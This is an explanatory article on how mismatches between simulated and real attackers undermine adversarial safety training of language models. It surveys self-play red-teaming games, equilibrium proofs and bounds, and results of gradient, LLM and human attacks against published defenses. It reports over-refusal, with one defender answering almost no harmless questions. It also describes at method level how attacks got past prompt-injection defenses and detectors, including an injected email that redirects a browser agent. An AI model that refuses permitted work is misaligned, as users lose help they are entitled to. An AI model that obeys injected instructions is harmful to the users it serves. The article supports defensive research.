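# Attacker model misspecification in game-theoretic safety training

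## The training game and its simulated attacker

Attacker model misspecification is a mismatch between the attacker a developer assumes when making an AI model safe and the attackers the model faces in use. It matters most for training methods that work like a game between two players, a defender and a simulated attacker. The defender is the model being trained. The simulated attacker is an algorithm, a second model or a collection of prompts that supplies inputs likely to make the defender misbehave. The defender learns to withstand those inputs, and the developer hopes it will also withstand real attackers, who have no reason to behave like the simulated one.

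Robustness to the simulated attacker often does not carry over to other attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses for language models, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks tuned to each defense. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defenses. Three of the twelve relied on training against known attacks, the simplest form of the training game.

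### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, gives a model to make it produce content that its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Somebody else hides an instruction in data that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the instruction diverts the model from the user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of a person who asks a browser agent to summarize unread mail, where one of the emails contains an instruction to forward tax documents to a stranger.

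In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the problem to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, as one stretch of text. Anyone who controls some of the data can therefore try to pass it off as instructions, a flaw similar to one that databases have had for decades.

Training a model to resist a fixed collection of known attacks leaves it vulnerable to attacks outside that collection. Developers can instead put an attacker inside the training process, where it can keep finding new weaknesses as old ones are fixed. OpenAI does this for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The company trained a language model to write prompt injections, and it trains the agent against the ones that currently work. It expects that prompt injection, like fraud, will never go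 away entirely.

### The min-max objective

The mathematics comes from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misread a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

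Here $x$ is an image from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ are the network's parameters, and the loss $L$ is large when the network answers wrongly. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, chosen from the set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$. In their experiments, $\mathcal{S}$ contained every change that altered each pixel's value by at most a fixed amount $\varepsilon$.

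The inner maximization is the attack, in which an algorithm searches for the most damaging change while the parameters are frozen. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random change and computes which direction raises the loss for each pixel. It then takes a small step in that direction, moves any pixel beyond the limit back within it, and repeats. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered images. On handwritten digits, with 40 attack steps per image and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the trained network still classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Without this training, a network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a much cruder, single-step attack.

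If the loss is close to zero for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ works, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$, and accuracy on the digits dropped sharply soon after the changes grew past 0.3. The guarantee also depends on the inner search finding something near the worst case. When the simulated attacker took only one large step, the network overfitted to the narrow range of images this produced and had no robustness to PGD. Training against the stronger PGD attacker failed for small networks, which gave the same answer to every image although they could have learned to classify ordinary images accurately.

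Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change text in small steps of this kind. In recent training games, a language model that learns to attack therefore does the inner search.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a game in which a single model plays against itself as both attacker and defender. Each round starts from one of 26,000 seed prompts taken from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Half the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, and half are harmless lookalikes, such as a request for one that reads public government files. Half of each kind go to the defender unchanged.

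The model is instructed to act as the attacker and rewrites the remaining requests. It disguises harmful requests while keeping their intent, and makes harmless ones look suspicious. It reasons in a hidden passage before writing the final prompt. The same model is then instructed to act as the defender. It receives only that prompt and reasons in private before replying.

The judge is the model or rule that decides who won. Here it is WildGuard, a classifier that labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains points for a harmless reply and for refusing if and only if the prompt is harmful. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's score on both counts, so the core of the game is zero-sum. Two further rewards, for correct formatting and for rewrites that keep the seed's intent, fall outside that core. Without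 harmless seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

Reinforcement learning then updates the shared weights using both roles' rewards, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Because the same weights receive opposite signals, Liu and colleagues normalize the two roles' scores separately, a step they found critical. Training stops after 200 updates, and a typical experiment takes two to four hours on four GPUs. Liu and colleagues also prove that at an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone, the judge would rate the defender's reply to any prompt as safe.

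### AdvGame: two separate models

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to sharing weights between attacker and defender. They argue that a model that writes harmful attacks when suitably prompted is therefore unsafe as a defender. In practice, the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B also refused to write attacks, so they used a copy with its refusals removed as the attacker. Their game, AdvGame, keeps the attacker and defender as separate models throughout.

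Each round starts from a seed known to be harmful or harmless. The attacker writes two versions of it, and a language model acting as judge checks whether each is faithful to the seed. The defender then writes two replies to each version that passes. The judge picks the more helpful reply if the seed is harmless, and the better deflection if it is harmful. A deflection offers safe information on a related subject. The judge then compares the two attacks by the defender's better reply to each, using the opposite standard, so an attack on a harmful seed wins if it drew out more compliance. Finally, the attacker and defender each update to raise the probability of their winning text relative to their losing text.

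The game is not zero-sum, meaning the attacker's reward is not simply the negative of the defender's. Paulus and colleagues avoided a zero-sum design because it would let the attacker win by making the defender output gibberish.

Training against a simulated attacker that learns seems to help. In AdvGame, a Qwen2.5-7B defender trained against a learning attacker failed on 4.7% of the jailbreak prompts in HarmBench, a standard test set, compared with 5.1% when the attacker had learned only the output format. The difference was larger on WildJailbreak's own jailbreak prompts, at 8.5% compared with 16.6%. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared self-play with training on unchanging prompts, using the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The failure rate on HarmBench was 6.4% with self-play and 8.4% with unchanging prompts, and on WildJailbreak it was 37.2% and 50.5%. The largest gains were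 on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds, so they may not extend fully to other prompts.

### Three kinds of attacker, and how to count their successes

Gradient attacks such as PGD use the model's internal derivatives to choose changes to the input, so they need access to the model's weights. The best-known example for text is GCG, which searches for a short string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to append to a request. GCG is slow. According to Nasr and colleagues, it usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a string of 20 tokens, and they still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable. An embedding-space attack skips the search and instead alters the vectors of numbers that represent the tokens.

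LLM attackers are language models that write attacks in ordinary prose. Some only need prompting. In PAIR, one model proposes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and revises, often succeeding in fewer than twenty queries. Others are trained with reinforcement learning, like the attackers in the two games above. OpenAI's attacker can also test a draft injection in a simulator, read how the agent would have behaved, and improve the draft before finalizing it.

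Developers and researchers ask or pay human red teamers to make a model fail so that they can learn from the failure. Nasr and colleagues, who recruited more than 500 red teamers through an online competition, think people are still the best source of attacks tailored to a particular defense, but large-scale testing with people is expensive and their skill varies a great deal. No training loop can call on a person thousands of times an hour, so humans mostly stand in for the real attacker in tests rather than in training.

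The usual measure for all three is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of its goals that an attack achieves. If the attacker gets k tries at each goal and needs only one success, the measure is ASR@k. An ASR is only as reliable as the judge that decides which attacks succeeded. Liu and colleagues reported that Self-RedTeam cut the ASR of a set of role-play jailbreaks against Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 22.2%. Paulus and colleagues ran the same benchmark on a Self-RedTeam model that its makers supplied, used GPT-4o to judge whether the replies were harmful, and got 36.3% both before and after the training. The two teams may not have tested identical versions of the model, but the change of judge could account for much of the disagreement. On HarmBench, their figures for the trained model are close, at 16.1% and 16.8%.

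### The parts of an attacker model

Every training game has an attacker model, a set of assumptions about who will attack and how, even if nobody wrote it down. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For training games, it helps to split capabilities into a strategy set and a budget, and to include timing under knowledge.

The strategy set, $\mathcal{S}$ in the formula, contains all the inputs or attack policies available to the attacker. In both language games it consists of single prompts in readable language, each a rewrite of a seed. Self-RedTeam caps them at 2,048 tokens. Paulus and colleagues deliberately exclude unreadable strings, arguing that separate filters can catch them. The set also excludes attacks spread over several turns of conversation, so Self-RedTeam training helped less against them. It lowered PAIR's success rate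 against Qwen2.5-7B from 30.5% to 18.5%, but that of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, only from 88% to 80%.

The budget is how much the attacker can search, measured in attempts, queries or computing time. Self-RedTeam's attacker gets one rewrite per seed and AdvGame's gets two, though both also keep what they learned in earlier rounds. The goal is whatever the judge rewards, which in these two games is a harmful reply or the refusal of a harmless request. Neither game therefore simulates an attacker who wants a user's private files.

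The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the weights to seeing only the model's replies. Timing concerns who moves last. During training both players change together, whereas a real attacker faces a finished model and has time to study it. That attacker may use a static attack, written without reference to the specific model, or an adaptive attack, revised in response to the model's behavior.

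Misspecification is an error in any of these parts, and it can make the simulated attacker too weak or too strong. An attacker that is too weak leaves vulnerabilities in the model, while one that is too strong can make the model useless, as happened to the small networks that gave every image the same label. In language models, the equivalent failure is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested a defender from latent adversarial training, in which the simulated attacker alters the model's internal activations directly, something nobody can do by typing a prompt. Harmful replies almost vanished, but the share of harmless test questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. The attacker's excess strength is a plausible cause, although their comparison does not isolate it. Some excess strength may still be useful. OpenAI lets its attacker read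 the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, to keep it ahead of them.

The misspecification gap is the defender's failure rate against the real attacker minus its failure rate against the simulated one. It is positive when the simulated attacker was too weak and negative when it was too strong. AdvGame provides an example if GCG is treated as the real attacker. After training, the Qwen defender failed on 11.3% of HarmBench goals when the simulated attacker had ten tries at each, and on 25.3% against GCG, a gap of 14 points. Before training, the gap was only 6 points (61.6% against GCG and 55.6% against the simulated attacker). Training removed about four fifths of the failures against the simulated attacker and about three fifths of those against GCG. GCG writes unreadable strings, has a far larger budget and uses the defender's gradients, and the gap does not show which of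 these differences from the simulated attacker mattered most.

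## What an equilibrium guarantees when the real attacker differs

Liu and colleagues proved that a defender at equilibrium replies safely to any prompt, but their trained models still show a misspecification gap. During training, the defender's rate of harmless replies settled near 100%. AutoDAN, an algorithm that generates readable jailbreaks by selection and mutation, still succeeded against the trained Qwen2.5-7B 33.6% of the time, down from 55.5% before training. A different judge scored the AutoDAN test, which may explain part of the difference between the training and AutoDAN results, but a model at the theorem's equilibrium should almost never have failed.

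### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem's game, the attacker $\pi_A$ picks a prompt $y_A$, the defender $\pi_D$ gives a reply $y_D$, and the judge assigns the pair a score $r(y_A, y_D)$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1. A safe reply scores zero or more, depending on how useful it is, and a bare refusal scores exactly zero. The defender wants a high average score and the attacker wants a low one:

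$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts and replies that the two players produce.

Theorem 1 states that if $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium of this game, then $r(y_A, \pi_D^*(y_A)) \ge 0$ for every prompt $y_A$.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some prompt draws an unsafe reply from the equilibrium defender. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average score at −1. Since the equilibrium attacker cannot gain by switching, it must already be holding the score at −1. But then the defender could raise the score to zero by refusing everything. That contradicts the equilibrium, so no such prompt exists.

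The guarantee covers every prompt that the simulated attacker could have sent, whether or not it did. At a true equilibrium, the guarantee therefore holds even if the real attacker is more skilled than the simulated one or has different aims. Misspecification does harm only if the real attacker can send prompts that the simulated one couldn't, or if the judge's score misses something that matters.

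The argument assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually sample their replies at random. In that case, the proof applies only to the average score. Suppose the equilibrium attacker sends only prompts on which the defender scores 0. On some other prompt, the defender might give a harmful reply, scoring −1, 30% of the time and a perfect reply, scoring 1, the other 70%. The average is 0.4, so the attacker has no reason to switch to this prompt. The defender has no reason to improve its replies either, since the attacker never sends this prompt. Both players are at equilibrium, yet a real attacker who sent the prompt ten times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

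Wen, He and colleagues (2026), who train separate attacker and defender models against each other in *MAGIC*, point out that the theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. They use a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe reply that scores at least zero, such a defender never gives a reply that scores below zero.

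This result is stronger, but it doesn't depend on the attacker, because it assumes the defender has found the best reply to every possible prompt. In practice, a defender learns from the prompts it sees in training, which the simulated attacker chooses. Wen and colleagues accept that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by freezing one model while they update the other.

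### What the proof needs and what training supplies

The Self-RedTeam proof assumes that the attacker can reach every prompt, training converges exactly to an equilibrium, the judge's verdicts match real harm, and a refusal is worth zero. Actual training essentially meets the last condition but only partly meets the other three.

In the game as Liu and colleagues implemented it, a refusal scores $r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$ on a harmful prompt and $r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}$ on a harmless one, where $r_{\text{harm}}$ is the number of points at stake on harmlessness and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ is the number at stake on refusing correctly. Neither score has to be zero, but the proof only needs refusing to score higher than harmful compliance. It always does, because complying harmfully with a harmful prompt scores $-r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}$.

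The theorem's game does not include the rewards for correct formatting and faithful rewrites. In an appendix on the theorem's scope, Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as limits on the policies each player may use. They conclude that the theorem holds unchanged against any attacker within those limits.

The guarantee as stated is slightly too strong. The limits on the players forbid the defender to refuse harmless requests and require the attacker to remain able to write harmless prompts. The proof relies on a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt, and the limits rule out both. It looks possible to repair the proof by using a defender that refuses only the harmful prompts on which it would otherwise fail, and an attacker that sends its winning prompt whenever the seed allows it. The repaired guarantee would cover only prompts that the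 attacker can write from some seed.

The trained attacker reaches even fewer prompts. The KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the starting model, keeps it close to familiar phrasing. When Llama 3.1 8B played both roles, its attacker also refused to write the attack in 25.3% of sampled turns, compared with at most 0.11% for the Qwen models.

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. Nobody can impose hard limits on a neural network's policy, so they use penalties and argue that large enough penalties bring the solution close to the equilibrium of the game with hard limits. This argument applies to the exact solution of the penalized game, which 200 updates of a neural network may not find.

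Their argument also leaves out the supervised examples of helpful answers that they mix into training to keep the model good at conversation. These examples seem to weaken the game's effect on safety. Without them, the Qwen2.5-14B defender failed on 27.2% of WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts instead of 37.2%. However, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell from 38.1% to 21.0%. A developer who wants a usable model may have to stop short of the equilibrium.

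AdvGame has a different equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues show that it exists and is unique if each player can set the probability of every text separately, which no real network can do. Uniqueness comes from penalizing each player for departing from a reference model, and the same penalty rules out a guarantee as absolute as Theorem 1. The best defender under such a penalty has the form

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

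where $R$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Any reply that the reference model could give keeps some probability. With their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, a harmful reply whose reward is 1 below that of a safe reply becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to it. If the rewards differ by only 0.2, the factor is about 7. An attacker would do best to look for prompts where the judge barely prefers the safe reply.

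In the theorem, a reply is safe if the judge scores it as safe. If the judge passes a harmful reply, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, so the game puts no pressure on the defender to stop giving it. To check whether their gains came from overfitting to WildGuard, the training judge, Liu and colleagues trained another defender with Qwen3Guard as the judge and scored it with WildGuard. It beat the original on 8 of 11 safety measures. Attack success rates also fell in the tests with PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming, which used other judges. The gains are therefore probably real, but the theorem requires a judge that is right about every reply, and tests of average performance cannot establish that.

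### The gap and the regret

Even exact convergence would not help against attacks that are missing from the simulation. To make this precise, let $F(d,a)$ be the share of attempts on which defender $d$ fails against attack $a$. Let $S$ be the simulated attacker's strategy set and $T$ the real attacker's. The worst-case failure rates are

$$F_S(d) = \max_{a\in S} F(d,a), \qquad F_T(d) = \max_{a\in T} F(d,a),$$

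and the misspecification gap is $F_T(d) - F_S(d)$. A second quantity, the regret, measures what the wrong simulation cost. If $d_S$ is the defender with the lowest $F_S$, then

$$\text{regret} = F_T(d_S) - \min_{d} F_T(d).$$

Regret is also a common yardstick in security games, which plan patrols against attackers whose aims are uncertain.

Suppose a developer can choose between two defenders, A and B, and there are three families of attack. The failure rates are invented for illustration.

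| Defender | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Worst of families 1 and 2 | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% | 80% | 12% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 30% |

A developer who simulates only families 1 and 2 selects A, whose worst case against them is 12%. A real attacker then uses family 3 and succeeds 80% of the time. With all three families in the game, the developer would have selected B, whose worst case is 30%. The gap is 80 − 12 = 68 points and the regret is 80 − 30 = 50 points.

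The optimization found an exact equilibrium of the smaller game, in which the developer chooses defender A and the attacker chooses family 2. The attacker would do worse with family 1 and the developer would do worse with B, so longer training or a better algorithm would lead to the same choice.

The size of the gap does not determine the regret. If B failed 85% of the time against family 3, A would be the right choice and the regret would be zero, with the gap still at 68 points. Suppose instead that the simulation includes all three families but real attackers can use only families 1 and 2. The developer selects B, which fails 25% of the time in use. The regret is 13 points, because A would have failed only 12% of the time, even though the gap is a reassuring −5 points. Measuring the gap takes one trained model and a set of new attacks. Measuring regret also requires the defenders that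 the developer could have trained instead, so in practice people mostly report something like the gap.

Both definitions assume that the real attacker finds the best attack available. Suppose instead that a fixed share of attacks comes from family 3 and the rest are split evenly between the other two families. A would then fail less often than B as long as that share stayed below about 19%. A developer who had seen few attacks from family 3 might reasonably prefer A. But attackers can switch to whatever works, so the share would probably rise once people learned that family 3 beats A.

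### Bounding the gap through the model's features

The 80% could not be predicted from the failure rates of 10% and 12%. Bounding the gap in advance requires an assumption about how the real attacker's options relate to the simulated attacker's. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) developed one for image classifiers in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*.

They define a threat model as a rule that gives, for each image $x$, the set of altered images an attacker may use. The source threat model $S$ is the one used in training, and the target threat model $T$ is the real attacker's. They assume $T$ includes everything in $S$ and more. For a classifier $f$, let $L_S(f)$ be the average loss when the attacker picks the worst image in $S(x)$, and $L_T(f)$ the same for $T(x)$. The misspecification gap, measured here in loss instead of failure rate, is $L_T(f) - L_S(f)$.

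The next step splits the classifier into a part $h$ that turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and a part $g$ that turns features into an answer. The variation of $h$ is the largest distance that an attacker can put between the features of two altered versions of the same image, averaged over images:

$$\mathcal{V}(h,T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

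If $g$ can magnify a difference in features by at most a factor $\sigma$, and the loss can magnify a difference in outputs by at most $\rho$, then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T).$$

This is because the losses of the worst image in $T(x)$ and the worst image in $S(x)$ differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times the distance between their features. Both images belong to $T(x)$, since $T$ includes $S$, so that distance is at most the largest feature distance between any two images in $T(x)$.

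The developer does not know $T$ and so cannot compute $\mathcal{V}(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume there is an expansion function $s$, an increasing function with $s(0)=0$ and $\mathcal{V}(h,T) \le s(\mathcal{V}(h,S))$ for every $h$ that training might produce. If one exists, reducing variation under the simulated attack also lowers the bound on variation under the real attack.

Sometimes no such function exists. For example, if the simulated attacker cannot change the image at all, the source variation is always zero, so the target variation cannot be inferred from it. For linear features, a linear expansion function provably exists between several common limits on pixel changes, provided that $h$ does not stretch some directions vastly more than others. When the limit is on the total size of the change, the function multiplies the source variation by $B\varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1$,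 where $B$ is an upper bound on the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the limits on the simulated and real attackers. If $B=3$ and the real attacker is allowed twice as much change as the simulated one, the target variation is at most six times the source variation.

For neural networks, they have only measurements. They computed source and target variation for 315 saved versions of a small image network, and all the points lay below a fairly shallow straight line. This suggests that an expansion function exists but doesn't prove it.

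### Variation regularization and its results

The bound suggests adding a penalty to adversarial training. For each image, the training algorithm runs the usual attack and also searches for the two allowed versions whose features are furthest apart. It then adds the distance between those features, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the loss. Dai and colleagues call this variation regularization.

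They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with two simulated attackers. One had a limit on the total change to the image, and the other had a limit on the change to each pixel. They also tested larger changes of both kinds, color shifts, and StAdv, an attack that warps the image slightly. The table gives the percentage of images that the ResNet-18 network still classified correctly.

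| Limit in training | Penalty weight | Unaltered images | Simulated attacker | Simulated attacker or warping | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total change | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| Change per pixel | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Change per pixel | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

Without the penalty, a network that withstood the total-change attacker on two thirds of images withstood warping on almost none. The penalty cut that gap from 66 percentage points to 33, even though training included no warped images. Against all the attacks together, the gap fell only from 66 points to 56. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, by 3 points with one simulated attacker and 10 with the other.

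Knowing the real attacks helps more than regularization. The same network, trained directly on all of the attacks, classified 27.2% of images correctly under the worst of them, compared with about 11% for the regularized networks.

A better simulated attacker can also achieve much of the accuracy gain that the penalty provides. One such attacker limits its changes by an estimate of how different two images look to a person. With a tight limit, the penalty raised accuracy under a similar mix of attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%. With twice the limit, accuracy was 27.8% without the penalty and 28.8% with it. But the network with the tight limit and the penalty classified 85.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 72% for the networks with the wider limit.

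### When the bound is informative

The bound is most useful when the source variation is small and the expansion function is shallow. The authors also proved a tighter version, which replaces the variation across $T$ with the distance, in the model's features, from each real attack to the nearest simulated one. Like the gap itself, this version falls to zero when the two attackers have the same options. It also suggests worrying about attacks that produce features unlike anything in training.

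The bound is a poor numerical forecast of the loss. Dai and colleagues used the fitted lines to predict the loss under twelve combinations of network and real attack. For a network trained without the penalty and then attacked with twice the per-pixel change, the predicted loss was 12.85 and the true loss 2.44. A bound of 12.85 gives no useful assurance, because a network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3. With the penalty, the prediction fell to 3.64 and the true loss to 1.76.

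Only two of the twelve predictions were below 2.3, and both were lower than the true loss (1.91 against 1.93, and 1.16 against 1.51). A valid upper bound cannot be lower than the true loss, so the fitted lines are not reliable as guarantees. The authors warn that the bounds can be loose and may predict losses poorly. Their theory has been more useful for finding something to penalize than for certifying a finished model.

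All of these experiments used images. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) extends regularized training to attackers that change over time, again with image distortions. No published work seems to apply the variation bound to a language model, and doing so would be difficult. A set of allowed rewrites is much harder to define than a limit on pixel changes. The features of a request also need to change a lot when a small edit makes a harmless request harmful, so a penalty on variation could encourage over-refusal if the allowed rewrites did not preserve intent exactly.

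The nearest equivalent for language models concerns attacks that, like GCG, append a string to a request. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked how long the strings in training must be to protect against longer ones in use. They proved a bound on the error under attack that grows with

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{real}}}}{M_{\text{sim}}}.$$

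Here $M_{\text{sim}}$ is the length of the simulated attacker's string and $M_{\text{real}}$ is the length of the real attacker's. Making the real attacker's string six times longer multiplies the term by about 2.4, and doubling the length of the strings used in training halves it. Training on strings whose length grows only as $\sqrt{M}$ should therefore be enough to withstand strings of length $M$.

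The proof covers a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinearities, which is much simpler than a chatbot. It learns to fit a straight-line relationship from examples in its prompt, and the attacker corrupts extra examples at the end. Fu and colleagues then trained five real language models against GCG and found that attack success did rise with the ratio. Training on 20-token strings cut the success rate of strings up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment. The real attacker here uses the same method as the simulated one and differs only in string length, so the bound does not extend to an attacker who writes a persuasive story instead.

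## Gradient attacks, LLM attackers and human red teamers compared

The simulated attacker in a training game is nearly always an algorithm, while many real attackers are people. If people find attacks that algorithms miss, a defender can do well in training and still fail in use. In 2024, people clearly found such attacks. Whether people still do is less clear, partly because LLM attackers have improved and partly because researchers have rarely given people and algorithms the same task under the same conditions.

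### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses with gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human red teamers. In all four attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores them against the defended model and uses the best to write better ones.

The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training got five tries to improve an attack in each of 32 sessions, and training then reinforced whatever had worked. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without changes to its weights, rewrote promising earlier attempts and another model scored the results from 1 to 10, repeating this for up to 800 queries to the target. The human red teamers were contestants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, who typed prompt injections into a web page and saw how the agent responded.

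For each defense, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they expected to work best. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Defense | Method | Attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special tokens | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted data | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
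| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist prompt injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Search | At least 90% each |
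| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 76% |

The attack success rate against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew how the defense worked. Human red teamers also found successful injections against every defense in the competition, including 265 against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON.

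Most of the developers had first reported near-zero attack success rates, usually from static attacks or generic algorithms with small budgets. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, had reported 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a test set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. Static attacks were just as misleading about GPT-5 Mini. AgentDojo's standard attack template never succeeded against it, with or without any of seven added defenses, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time without an added defense and between 47% and 81% of the time with one.

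Of the twelve defenses, Data Sentinel is the closest to a training game, because its developers trained the detector with a min-max objective. In their own tests, which included GCG, the detector missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement learning attack got past it in every trial by using text that redefined the model's task instead of openly replacing it. Training against an optimizing attacker did not protect the detector from a different, stronger one.

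### People and search on 29 shared scenarios

The competition and the search attack overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a combination of an AgentDojo task, a model and a defense. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with 800 queries per scenario. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

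A gap of six percentage points across 29 scenarios is about two scenarios, which is too small to show that a strong individual beats the search, especially since people could spend more effort on some scenarios than on others. The results do show that a crowd beat a single run of the search, but a crowd has a large advantage simply because it makes many attempts. If 200 poor attackers each had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 98% of the time.

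Fewer than 500 people attempted most scenarios, but that still meant many independent attempts, while the search ran only once per scenario. The search's results varied a lot between runs, and it tended to stop improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues think it would have benefited from several independent runs, so a fairer test might compare many people with many runs of the search.

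Other differences put the human contestants at a disadvantage. Nobody told them which defenses were in place, whereas the search received the detectors' confidence scores. Contestants also earned points only if they left the user's own task intact, a requirement the search did not have. Shorter attacks earned more points, so some contestants kept trimming attacks that already worked.

Human red teamers look much weaker when success is measured per submission. With Spotlighting in place, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, although 43.7% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages include beginners and people who resubmitted the same attack many times. They are also an unreliable measure of the defenses, because who attempted each version may have differed. Attacks on four of the six models in the Spotlighting challenge succeeded more often with the defense than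 without it. Spotlighting may have made these models more vulnerable, but a difference in attackers could also explain the result.

### The missing test of gradient attacks

Nasr and colleagues tried a gradient attack on only one defense, RPO, where it did about as well as reinforcement learning. Both attacks succeeded almost every time, so it is hard to tell which is stronger, and the human red-teaming competition did not include RPO. Their results therefore don't show how gradient attacks, LLM attackers and human red teamers rank against each other.

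An older experiment comes closer to a three-way test. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked a model that had undergone machine unlearning, which is intended to remove hazardous knowledge. Human red teamers extracted answers to 22 of 43 biosecurity questions that the model was no longer supposed to be able to answer. The two gradient attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, extracted answers to 4 and 5. Among the attacks that use a language model to write jailbreaks, GPTFuzzer got 5 and PAIR got 1. All six automated attacks together got answers to 11 of the questions.

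Human red teamers were therefore well ahead in 2024, but the numbers are too small and too mixed to rank gradient attacks against LLM attackers. The budgets also differed greatly. The red teamers spent 240 hours in total and chose which questions to work on, while the automated attacks ran with their default settings. The LLM attackers of the time used only prompting, not the reinforcement learning or long searches that Nasr and colleagues used a year later.

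### Separating people from multiple turns

Li and colleagues' main experiment tested four defenses applied to Llama 3 8B, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three experienced red teamers tried each request in an ordinary chat window, each for at most 30 minutes. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes. The experiment used the same six automated attacks, each limited to one message per conversation. The table gives attack success rates.

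| Defense | People | All six automated attacks together | Best automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
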